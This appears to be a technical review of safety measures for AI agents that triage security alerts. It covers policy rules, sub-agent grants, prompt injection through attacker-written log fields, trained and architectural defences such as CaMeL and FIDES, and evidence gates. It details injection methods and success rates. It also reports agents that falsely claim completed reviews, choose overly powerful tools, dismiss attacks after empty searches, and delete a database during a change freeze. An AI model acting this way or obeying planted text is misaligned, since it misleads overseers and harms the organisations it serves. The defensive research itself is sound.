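Rules could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline and 17 of 18 for the car, but only 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Language models had written the medical requirements because the original benchmark had none. The overall 74% is therefore a rough guide to policies for specialised agents, and it may not apply to a SOC.

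In the last part of the study, all the agents had the requirements in their prompts, and they worked either with or without fixed rules outside the model. The second column of the table below shows how many tasks had at least one violation that a rule could have stopped.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
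| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules on, these violations fell to zero, but only because the researchers defined a violation as an action the rules would block. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the rules on, which is more informative. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical assistants, but the airline gains could easily be chance, since that test had only 50 tasks.

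Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. When a rule blocked an action, the agent learned which requirement it had broken and could try something else. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, however, models often responded to errors by choosing a more powerful tool. Those errors were temporary faults unrelated to permission, which may explain the difference. A SOC should probably have its monitor give a clear reason for each denial and make sure no broader tool could achieve the same result.

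Some of the study's rules are also weak because they rely on the agent to identify the requester. To cancel a ticket, for example, the agent had to supply a user's identity, which the rule compared with the ticket's owner. A confused or manipulated model could supply the owner's identity when somebody else was asking. In a SOC, the monitor should take the requester's identity from the login system.

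### Rules compared with a second model

A company could instead have a second model judge each action before it runs. This model could read the whole trace and take into account details that no rule covers. For example, the trace might show that the payroll laptop's owner had told the help desk she was travelling, which would make an unfamiliar login less suspicious.

Hong and colleagues recommend enforcing requirements with fixed rules where possible, and using judges for the most important of the remaining requirements. They argue that a judge takes extra time and can still be wrong. But they did not compare the two approaches, so their study does not show how many violations a good judge would have missed.

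Suppose the triage agent makes 40 out-of-scope requests a year and a judge catches 95% of them. Two will get through, and nobody can predict which two. A fixed rule stops all 40 if it covers them and none if it doesn't. A judge also takes more testing to improve than a rule does, and its answers may change when the provider updates the model.

Rules therefore suit limits that a company can state exactly and that must never be broken, such as a ban on isolating servers. A judge is more useful for questions such as whether the evidence justifies taking someone's laptop offline. It can also object to actions that are justified. If it objects to one legitimate isolation in 20, the lead will get extra calls at night and may start approving everything.

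### Vague policies and harmful sequences

Some requirements are too vague for a fixed rule. For example, under the airline policy, the agent could not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, but people can disagree about what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". A program can check that easily, but a customer who asks for her money back without using that word would get nothing.

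A SOC's playbook has similar problems. The instruction "Isolate machines that show signs of serious compromise" doesn't define "serious." A company could replace it with a list of alert types, which would be easier to enforce but would miss an attack that triggers none of them. Hong and colleagues also found that rules could not enforce requirements about tone, invented information or, in some cases, the order of steps. A monitor can ensure that the agent isolates only permitted machines, but not that the agent's explanation for isolating them is true.

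A monitor that checks one action at a time can also miss harm caused by several permitted actions together. Suppose three laptops trigger the same alert, and the agent isolates them all from the network. The policy allows each isolation, and three is below the hourly limit. But if the laptops belong to the technicians on call that night, nobody on call can log in to fix the problem or reverse the isolations.

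A rule that depends on earlier actions could prevent this, for example by always leaving at least one on-call laptop connected. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements in Hong and colleagues' study needed methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information. This may be because dangerous sequences are rare in ordinary work, or because the people and models that wrote the policies missed them.

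### Grants passed on to sub-agents

If an investigation is too large for one agent, the triage agent might start three sub-agents to examine different groups of laptops. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* lists how a grant of authority should pass to sub-agents as one of the field's open problems.

If each sub-agent receives a copy of the night-shift lead's grant, the hourly limit applies to each agent separately. Four agents with five isolations each can then take 20 laptops offline in an hour, although the lead agreed to five. The monitor should count isolations for the whole case, whichever agent requests them.

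A sub-agent's grant should also never cover more or last longer than its parent's, and it should usually cover less. A sub-agent that only searches logs doesn't need to isolate anything, so the monitor should block any attempt to do so. The monitor can enforce these limits only if each sub-agent has its own identity. If they all share the triage agent's account, the monitor can't tell which one made a request.

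It is less clear who should decide what each sub-agent may do. The lead can't write a new grant every time the triage agent divides up its work. The triage agent could choose which part of its own grant to pass on, and the monitor could make sure it never passes on more than it has. But the triage agent might still give the log searcher unneeded permission to isolate laptops, just as models in the tool-choice experiments picked more powerful tools than their tasks required. For common jobs such as searching logs, the company can avoid this by writing a small fixed grant in advance.

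## Instructions hidden in security data

A sub-agent that can only search logs can't isolate a computer, but it can still report a false conclusion. Attackers write some of the text it reads and may intend it to influence the agent.

Attackers choose the body of a phishing email, the names of the files they leave on a laptop and the usernames they try at a login page. When they probe a website, they also choose the address they request and the user agent, the short text a browser sends to identify itself. Good logging systems record all of this exactly as it arrives. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that such records carry attackers' words into every program that reads the logs.

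The triage agent is almost certain to read the attacker's text, because that text often set off the alert. An agent that books travel, by comparison, sees a planted instruction only if it opens the page that contains it. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the company's network. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) observe in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that one request to a public website can carry both an attack and an instruction to overlook it. The company can't simply delete the fields that attackers control, because those fields often contain the best evidence.

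The agent therefore has to read this text closely without following any instructions in it. That is difficult for a language model because it receives the night-shift lead's instructions and the attacker's log entry as one sequence of text.

### Wrong verdicts, harmful actions and leaks

The most obvious danger is a harmful action, such as disabling Ortiz's account because a log entry contained an instruction to do so. The agent could also leak data, for example by copying a password from a log into a query to an outside service. A wrong verdict is harder to notice, such as when the agent closes an alert about a real attack as harmless or leaves the attack out of a summary.

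An agent can reach a wrong verdict without making a forbidden tool call. The triage agent is allowed to close alerts, so a reference monitor that checks only the agent's permissions would let it close one wrongly. Even an agent without tools can cause this harm if an analyst relies on its incorrect summary.

An attacker can also plant false evidence against harmless systems. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* warns that fabricated signs of compromise may end up in an agent's report, where analysts will tend to believe them because the rest of the report is well supported. The company might then block a supplier's address or spend the night investigating the wrong server. False evidence need not contain an instruction, so it is unclear whether Li and Zhao's resistance coordinate, B(a), would cover it.

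### Experiments with hostile logs

Pandey and Bhujang measured wrong verdicts directly. They generated logs of common attacks, such as attempts to break into a database through a web form, and added hostile text to one attacker-controlled field in each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which had no tools, then had to classify each event, summarise it or recommend a response.

The researchers tried four kinds of hostile text: direct orders to ignore the model's instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the system's own output, and text disguised as encoded data. They tested each kind on three tasks at four levels of defence, with 120 malicious logs in each of the 48 conditions. On average, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest.

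These averages flatter the defences, because two of the four kinds hardly ever worked. Blunt orders never produced a wrong classification, and the disguised text failed every time. An attacker would use whatever works, so the highest success rate in each condition is more informative:

| Task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | Marked, with a fixed set of answers |
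|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

No defence was best for all three tasks. Restricting the model to fixed answers seems to have made classification more vulnerable, since false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time with the restriction and 15% with marking alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction comes too late, after the model has processed the claim and treated it as true.

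The summaries were the most vulnerable. In the 96% case, none explicitly called the event benign. They omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A program that searched for a false all-clear would have missed nearly all of these failures.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and the logs were synthetic, so a current model might do much better. But the attackers in this test could not see the model's answers and try again. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research, which predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended model, but the actual rate was zero. A company should therefore test the model it actually uses, since published attack rates quickly go out of date and may be too high or too low.

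Other experiments test whether hidden instructions can make agents take harmful actions, mostly using agents that repair computer systems. *LogJack* (2026) describes a test in which eight models from seven providers debugged systems using five categories of cloud log that contained 42 hostile texts. The most vulnerable model, Llama 3.3 70B, ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials in the benchmark's active mode. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports similar work by Pasquini and colleagues, whose manipulated telemetry succeeded 90% of the time on average against IT-operations agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also got past three programs designed to detect injections.

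Repair agents have more reason to run commands than triage agents, and these models are now old. But the results show that an attacker who can only influence a log may be able to act through an agent with far more authority.

### Filtering the logs

A company can try to remove hostile text before the model reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a filter that uses the known structure of telemetry blocked attacks that had steered IT-operations agents into compromising their own systems. The filter did not hurt normal performance. This approach should work well for a field such as a port number, where anything except a number is suspicious, but less well for an email body, which can contain almost any text.

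For free text, the filter has to recognise an injection by its content. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes such a filter for an agent connected to a SIEM. The filter raised the share of injections detected from 25.0% to 94.5%, with false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless inputs. A SOC that checked 3,000 alerts a day would get about three false alarms a day, a manageable number.

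The missed 5.5% is a bigger problem because attackers can easily try again. If each new text had an independent 5.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 13 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a burst of blocked ones should alert somebody, but the company can't rely on the filter to stop every attack.

A smaller test in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) had a similar result, with a filter catching 18 of 20 hostile log entries. With so few entries, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

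The SIEM agent has a second defence for text that gets past its filter. The model can only pick from a closed list of actions, and other software turns its choice into a command and checks every input. This prevents an attacker from using the model to write commands. In live tests with three attack sequences, the software intercepted both of the model's errors, imprecise targets and drift from the intended action. It could not check whether the model had interpreted the logs correctly.

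### Training models to ignore planted orders

Developers can also train the model to resist hidden instructions. A method called StruQ puts instructions and data in separately marked sections, then trains the model on examples with orders in the data so that it learns to follow only the instruction section. Another, SecAlign, shows the model pairs of answers to an input with a planted order and trains it to prefer the safe answer. Ranking instructions by source is a more detailed version of StruQ's separation, with several levels of authority instead of two.

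*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* cites Li and Zhao's *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) on the side effects of such training. Defended models failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model, and timeouts rose from 13% to as much as 99%. Li and Zhao used 97 everyday AgentDojo tasks, with a limit of ten steps each, to test small open models from 2024. They also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results to see whether harmless text would set off the defences.

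| Model and training | Failed at the first step | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defence | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 77% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 47% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 5% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B, no added defence | 2% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 76% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 46% | 99% |

SecAlign took Llama from 13% to 36% and Mistral from 50% to 99%. These are serious losses, with Llama's rate nearly tripling and Mistral's roughly doubling. Neither model went from 13% to 99%, which would be a more than sevenfold rise.

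First-step failures also matter less than they seem to. Llama with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but finished 80% of all tasks within the limit, so it must have recovered from most of its early failures. Li and Zhao's claim that retries repeatedly run into the same failure fits the Mistral models much better than Llama with StruQ.

The exception in the table is Meta's own version of SecAlign, which lost almost no performance. This suggests that the damage comes from particular ways of training rather than from injection defences in general. In Li and Zhao's sample of SecAlign training data, a user asks for the contents of a file that contains a planted instruction. In the preferred answer, the model declines to follow the instruction but doesn't give the user the contents either. A model trained on many such examples could easily learn to stop working whenever something looks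 suspicious, whereas a triage agent should ignore the instruction and keep investigating.

### Did the defences make the models less safe?

Li and Zhao also make the stronger claim that defence training can leave a model easier to attack. On their set of difficult prompts, the undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7% of attacks, while the StruQ version refused 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* relies on this result to argue that safety training can have negative value.

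The set can't support that conclusion, because Li and Zhao selected attacks that had already succeeded against defended models. They chose 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the other 129 because they worked against several defences. Li and Zhao write that the set is for studying types of failure and does not estimate overall performance. It does prove that a defended model sometimes complies with an attack that an undefended one refuses, but it can't show whether such cases outnumber the attacks that the training stops.

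They also criticise Meta's version, which relies on the software to put untrusted text in a separate type of message. They consider this circular because the software would first have to identify which text is an attack. But the software only has to identify where the text came from. This is often straightforward in a SOC, since the user agent in a web log comes from outside the company whether or not it contains an attack.

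When Li and Zhao did label tool results this way, the agent completed 89.7% of its tasks and gave no security warnings. They count the lack of warnings as a failure to defend, but it may equally be a sign of a good defence, because an agent that ignores a planted phrase and finishes its job has no need to refuse. A warning would still be useful to the analyst, who would want to know that somebody is trying to manipulate the agent.

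A companion study, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence that some trained defences react to superficial features. It tested models on two harmless exam questions in a row. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 with the StruQ defence rejected 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones, compared with 0.5% and 4% without the defence. Adding a single word that is common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. A triage agent that reacted to position and wording in this way would fail on ordinary work, because logs usually come after the instructions in its input and are full of words such as "override" and "sudo" (a command for running something as an administrator).

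Both studies used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so their percentages are not error rates for the large commercial models most SOCs would buy. Providers often report resistance to injection in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests. A model can resist every attack by doing nothing, so a company should read those results together with the same model's scores on ordinary tool use.

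### Planning before reading

Developers can arrange the system so that hostile text never reaches the model that makes decisions, instead of relying on that model to resist it. Willison proposed doing this in 2023 with two models. The planner has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to an isolated model that has no tools.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this idea. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, the planner receives the user's trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program before any outside data arrives. Other software then runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the isolated model extracts the necessary value, and the software stores it in a variable. Nothing the isolated model reads can change the plan.

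An attacker might still change the values that the plan uses. Suppose the plan is to find the account an intruder has taken over and disable it. If the attacker can get the isolated model to extract Ortiz's name instead, a sound plan will lock out the wrong person. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call. The policy could block any call to disable an account whose name came from an attacker-controlled field.

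*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends this approach to companies that can't retrain their models, since it works without access to a model's internals. The paper also notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance what a plan will do with data.

The bigger difficulty for a SOC is that an agent often learns where to look next only from the logs it has just read, which also makes exact tool lists hard to write. A plan can include conditions, such as isolating a laptop only if its logs show a particular file, but the planner has to anticipate each condition at the start.

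### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner decide its next step as it goes along. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to all data that enters the agent. An integrity label is either T, for trusted, or U, for untrusted. When the system derives a value z from two others, x and y, it combines their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

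The symbol ⊔ means taking the more restrictive of two labels, so T ⊔ U = U. A summary of ten trusted records and one untrusted record is therefore untrusted.

The same rule applies to the planner's context, which is everything it has read so far. If the planner reads untrusted text, its context becomes untrusted, and so does every action it requests afterwards. A policy can then forbid consequential actions from an untrusted context, no matter how convincing the text is.

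Confidentiality labels list who may read a piece of data. If SOC staff and the personnel department may read one record, and SOC staff and an outside supplier may read another, only SOC staff may read a summary of both. The system blocks any message with a recipient who is not on the list. If the triage agent follows a planted instruction to send a password to an outside service, the system blocks the message because the service is not on the password's list. Someone who can see which services the agent contacts, and in what order, might still learn a little about the investigation.

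A simple version of this system soon becomes unusable, because one untrusted log field would stop the agent from doing anything important. FIDES therefore hides untrusted values in variables and shows the planner only the variable names. The planner can query an isolated model about a variable's contents and limit the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a single yes or no can't contain an order to disable an account, so a policy may allow actions based on that answer that it would block if the planner had read the full text.

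Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 planted orders, while FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. The zero partly reflects how they set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack came through a field that FIDES trusted by mistake. They also left out cases where an attack altered a text without changing the agent's actions, such as an attack that makes a summary misleading in a SOC.

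When nobody was attacking, the protection reduced average task completion across the benchmark's four settings from about 84% for the ordinary agent to about 50% for FIDES with its checks on. A simpler agent with the same checks completed 42%, so hiding values in variables recovered some of the loss. FIDES's advantage over that simpler agent roughly doubled with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, and current models would probably handle the variables even better.

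Some of the drawback would remain even with a perfect model, because some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. These made up 5–10% of tasks in the office and travel settings but over 40% in the banking and messaging ones. Alert triage consists almost entirely of such tasks. The restricted answers are designed for them, but Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in the benchmark test, so it is unclear how well they work in practice.

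### One log field with labels on

Suppose somebody tries to break into the company's staff portal at ten past three in the morning. The attacker fills the user agent field with text that presents the traffic as harmless and asks for Ortiz's account to be disabled. Ortiz runs the portal and would be the first to notice a break-in. With labels on, the triage agent handles the alert as follows:

1. The lead's instructions and the alert number enter the planner's context with the label T.
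2. The planner requests the portal's logs, and the software labels each field. The time and the server's name are T, because the company's own systems wrote them. The requested address, the username and the user agent are U.
3. The software puts the untrusted fields in variables. The planner sees the times, the server's name and the variables' names, so its context is still T.
4. The planner asks the isolated model whether the requests look like an attempted break-in, and permits only yes or no. The isolated model reads the hostile text.
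5. The isolated model believes the text and answers no. The software labels the answer as an untrusted yes-or-no value and shows it to the planner.

Ortiz's account stays open because the planner never read the request to disable it, and the isolated model had no tool to disable it and no way to pass on the name. If the planner had opened the field and tried to follow the instruction, its context would have become U, and the policy would have blocked it from disabling the account.

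The labels also help when the attacker gives no orders. An attacker could try to log in as Ortiz several hundred times, hoping the agent will conclude that the account has been stolen and disable it. Since the name comes from the username field, it has the label U, and a policy that requires a trusted account name would stop the agent from disabling the account. The policy would also stop the agent if the theft were real, so the night-shift lead would have to decide whether to disable the account.

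The verdict, however, is wrong. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can still manipulate the isolated model's answer. A single yes or no carries too little information to do much harm in their office tasks, but in triage it is the whole verdict, so an attacker only needs to change one answer.

If the policy for closing alerts accepts yes-or-no answers from the isolated model, the agent closes the alert and nobody sees the attack. If the policy requires a fully trusted context, the agent can't close any alert whose evidence includes outside text, so the analysts keep nearly all of their backlog.

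A sensible compromise would let the agent escalate an alert on the basis of untrusted text, but never close one on that basis alone. To close this alert as an approved test, the agent would also need a record the attacker couldn't have written, such as an entry in the company's own list of scheduled tests. The labels can help by showing who wrote each record. This check works less well when the attacker makes the requests look like a customer's clumsy typing, because no internal record would show whether they were malicious.

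The labels can also be wrong. If the attacker gets control of the portal's server, the times and server names in its logs should no longer be labeled T. The company would have to treat everything from that machine as untrusted from the moment of the break-in, but it may not discover the break-in until days later.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* suggests that once a check outside the model guarantees safe actions, companies have a reason to remove the model's own defences. This is plausible for Ortiz's account, but the isolated model in step 4 has to read the hostile text and judge it correctly, and the labels don't help it do that. If the company removed that model's trained resistance, the attacker could more easily get it to answer "no".

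## Evidence for an agent's findings

When the isolated model answers "no" and the triage agent closes the staff-portal alert, the agent might write that the requests were "consistent with scheduled testing". An analyst can't tell from this whether the agent found the test on the company's schedule or only thought a test was the likely explanation.

Grounding is the degree to which a finding cites evidence that the agent read and that bears on the claim. A knowledgeable reader can easily believe a plausible report, but a supported report also lets the reader look up the record behind each claim and check that it fits the claim. If the agent never opened the test schedule, its finding about a scheduled test has no grounding. The finding is also unsupported if the agent opened the schedule but cites a test of a different server.

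### Closing an alert after an empty search

A wrongly closed alert is a safety failure because the attacker keeps their access while the SOC stops investigating. Refusals and permission checks don't prevent it, because closing alerts is ordinary work that the agent is allowed to do.

Tsegai and colleagues read the traces of their five GPT-4.1 designs to see what happened before the agents dismissed attack alerts. One design, which alternates between reasoning and searching, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attacks when their searches found nothing. But an empty result only shows that one search found nothing, perhaps because the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine.

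A SOC that spot-checks only a few closures could easily overlook this habit because most of them are correct. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 that dismissed a real attack, so almost one in five closures was wrong.

Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One design reviewed its decisions and corrected 16 errors, but changed 79 correct decisions to incorrect ones. Another wrote questions to check its decisions against, and corrected 25 errors but introduced 132. In 74 of the first design's 95 changes, the agent retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

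### Reports of work that the agent did not do

An agent's report can also describe work that never happened. *MCAIR* (2026) defines this failure with two yes-or-no judgements about a task x. The value φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the trace τ supports the claim that the agent completed the task, and φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the final report R claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

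φ_report(x, R) > φ_exec(x, τ).

Suppose the triage agent searches the payroll laptop's logs but misses half an hour of them. If it claims a full search in its note, φ_report is 1 and φ_exec is 0. If it mentions the gap, both are 0, so the note is faithful even though the task is unfinished.

Current models often claim to have completed reviews when they have not. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one assigned file, meaning it read none of that file's distinctive lines. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, so the models did not skip files for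 lack of space.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. A triage agent that makes five log queries has less to skip than one that has a lot to read. But if it divides the work among sub-agents, it may repeat their false claims. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges this problem in Claude Opus 5.

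A second model that reads an agent's report may miss a false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of everyday apps, such claims accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal when they have finished. Model judges tended to miss these failures because they treated confident wording or a long series of actions as signs of success.

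A correct verdict doesn't prove that the agent investigated. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) scored an agent's verdicts separately from the evidence it found, using 794 test cases built from past incident patterns at Amazon Web Services. The agent recognised 97.1% of attacks, but in those cases it found only 41.9% of the facts that experts expected an investigation to add to the alert. In the extreme case, which the researchers call "alert parroting", an agent only rewords the alert, so it is right whenever the alert is right.

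### Traces from 1,500 security runs

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, measured success, refusal and grounding separately. They wrote 30 small vulnerability-analysis tasks, all using local code with known flaws that the agents had permission to examine. There were six tasks of each of five types:

- locate a flaw
- check whether a program's users could reach it
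- prove that it could be triggered
- confirm that a patch fixed it
- write a report for the people who would repair it

Fixed checks determined whether each run succeeded. A separate grounding score counted one point for opening an expected file and one each for naming the file, the function, the type of flaw and a piece of local evidence.

The researchers tested four pairs of open models. Each pair had an official version with its developer's alignment training and a less-restricted version from a third party. Every version attempted every task five times. The researchers also ran the official Gemma 31B with two other prompts, and in one they stated that the work was authorised. These runs produced 1,500 security traces, and the researchers collected another 800 from ordinary coding tasks.

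| Model pair | Success, official | Success, less restricted | Grounding, official | Grounding, less restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The less-restricted version of Gemma 31B succeeded in 21 of 150 runs, and the official version in one. For Qwen and Llama, the official version succeeded more often, although the two Qwen versions differed by only five successful runs, which could easily be chance. The less-restricted Llama failed at using the tools in 124 of its 150 runs.

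The traces from the official Gemma 31B model contain no refusals or unsafe actions, so refusals do not explain its failures. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help, and it succeeded in none of those 150 runs.

The two 31B versions differed in what they wrote after reading the code. The less-restricted version named the right function in 81% of runs, compared with 41% for the official one. In one run, the official version opened the correct file and wrote a plausible report about the function `read_user_file`, but the flaw was in `open_user_file`. A developer who trusted that report would have fixed the wrong function.

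No Gemma condition succeeded on the proof or patch tasks, with 30 attempts at each type. In one attempt, the less-restricted 31B model wrote a well-grounded report that named the right file and function and described evidence of the flaw, but its claim remained unproven because it did not supply the runnable check that the task required.

### What the coding tasks rule out

Taken alone, the Gemma security results might suggest that alignment training harms security work. If the harm were specific to security, the gap between the two versions should shrink or disappear on ordinary coding, where a cautious model has little to avoid.

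The gap between the official and less-restricted versions grew instead. On 12 small coding tasks, the official Gemma 31B succeeded in none of its 60 runs, while the less-restricted version succeeded in 40.0%. On eight standard repair tasks, the rates were 0% and 37.5%. The smaller Gemma pair showed the same pattern, with 0% against 51.7% on the first set and 0% against 25.0% on the second. Whatever made the official versions fail also affected work unrelated to security.

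The test software may be part of the cause, since it would be surprising for a recent 31-billion-parameter model to fail all 100 small coding runs. When the researchers used a stricter version of the software on ten of the security tasks, the official model failed to use the tools correctly in every run. They then made the software correct some common errors, but others may have remained. The less-restricted versions may also differ from the official ones in ways other than their willingness to refuse, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment training. Refusals don't explain the results here, although defenders do encounter them, as the student competition showed.

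The grounding score is also limited because a program computed it by searching for expected words, so a report that called `open_user_file` safe would still earn a point for naming it. Two AI reviewers who independently read 120 traces agreed on success or failure in 93% of them, but their labels matched the study's original ones in only 37% and 47%. The study's findings on whether a run failed are therefore more reliable than its explanations of why.

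### Hard and soft evidence

David and Gervais graded agents with fixed checks after the agents finished. Ng and colleagues want the surrounding software to run such checks before it lets an agent finish. An evidence gate accepts a task as finished only when specified, independently verifiable evidence exists.

The gate relies on a trace that nobody can quietly edit. Ng and colleagues describe each event in a trace as

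e_i = (k_i, t_i, p_i, h_i),

where k_i is the type of event, such as a tool call or a person's approval, t_i is the time and p_i is the content. The last part, h_i, is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from data. Each hash also depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1}).

Since e_i already includes h_i, the function H presumably applies to the other three parts.

If event 14 records that a search timed out and someone later changes it to "no results", its hash and every hash after it will no longer match. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes, so the company should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. The software that runs the tools should write the events, because a model could record a search it never made.

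Evidence for a claim is hard if a fixed program can accept or reject it by checking an outside record, without trusting the model. Evidence that relies on what the model wrote is soft, and this includes the model's written reasoning, however detailed. For example, a triage agent's statement that an email came from a known supplier is soft evidence, while a match between the sender's domain and the company's supplier list is hard evidence.

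Analysts at a university SOC made a similar distinction on their own. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that two researchers built while working there as analysts. At first, the assistant wrote out the results of its lookups. The text was correct, but the analysts would not accept it without checking, and they used the assistant on only three tickets in more than four weeks.

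The researchers then had the software screenshot every lookup page. The model could only produce text, so it could not have invented the images. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the next 105 tickets. Three earlier tickets are too few for a proper comparison, but the change suggests that analysts care about where evidence comes from as well as whether it is correct.

### A gate for one phishing alert

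At 5.40 one morning, a payroll clerk reports an email that seems to come from the firm that prints the company's payslips. It asks her to open an invoice. The triage agent decides that the email is genuine and asks to close the alert. The gate could require the following:

| Requirement | How software checks it |
|---|---|
| The agent read the reported email | The copy in the trace has the same hash as the mail server's copy |
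| The email came from the supplier | The mail server confirmed the sender's domain, and the domain is on the supplier list |
| Every link leads to the supplier | The software extracts the links itself and compares their final addresses with the list |
| The agent looked for other recipients | A search of all mailboxes finished without errors and returned at least the reported email |
| No recipient went on to an unfamiliar site | A web-log search covers every recipient since delivery, returns no unfamiliar site, and has no gaps in the logs |
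| Every finding has a source | Each finding in the closing note cites a tool result in the trace |

The requirement about other recipients guards against misleading empty search results. The clerk's email is certainly in a mailbox, so a search that returns nothing must have gone wrong.

Suppose the web-log search times out after covering four of the six recipients. Without a gate, the agent might write that it found no suspicious activity and close the alert, removing it from the queue. With the gate, the system rejects the closure and reports which requirement failed. The agent repeats the search for the other two recipients, and the gate accepts the result. If the search had failed again, the alert would have gone to an analyst with the gap marked.

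The company would need a different list for each common type of alert. Ng and colleagues say that writing these lists is a one-time engineering task, which seems optimistic because suppliers, log sources and attackers' methods change.

Some harmless alerts would also fail because there is no record to check. At the university, the assistant was unsure about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of these involved the same kind of tunnel, a connection that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but none of the assistant's tools contained that fact. A gate would send every such alert to a person until somebody recorded that fact where software could check it.

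### False completions and missing gates

Ng and colleagues looked for past incidents that an evidence gate might have caught. They collected 31 undisputed false completions and one disputed case. In a false completion, an AI system presents its output as correct or finished when known facts contradict it. Invented content was the largest group, with 13 of the 32 cases, followed by broken work with eight.

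For each case, they identified the minimum evidence that the gate should have required. In 23 cases, this was a citation lookup, a log or a test run, which software can often check easily. Five cases required a person's approval, which is harder to count as evidence that a finding is true.

The audit shows that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected only failures. They also chose each requirement after learning what had gone wrong, whereas a company has to choose its requirements beforehand. Finding a suitable check for each of the 32 failures in hindsight therefore doesn't mean that a working gate would have caught them all. The cases also lean towards English-language coverage.

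A gate on finished work also acts too late to prevent some harm. A coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a database during a freeze on changes and created 4,000 fake users. A gate could have rejected the agent's account of its work, but only a check before the deletion could have saved the database.

In a separate audit, Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems, 11 of them deployed products or tools. Eleven systems captured the output of their tools and nine recorded changes to files, but only two documented a check that finished work must pass. One was GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose check depends largely on tests developers have written. The other was OSWorld, a benchmark that checks whether an agent completed its task.

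The researchers gave four other systems partial credit, so the count of two depends on their threshold for full credit. They also scored only what companies had published, so an undocumented gate would not count. Most of the 12 were coding agents and none was a SOC product, so the audit is weak evidence about triage agents. The audit does suggest that many developers already collect the records a gate would need but leave the user to check them.

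### Authentic evidence for a wrong conclusion

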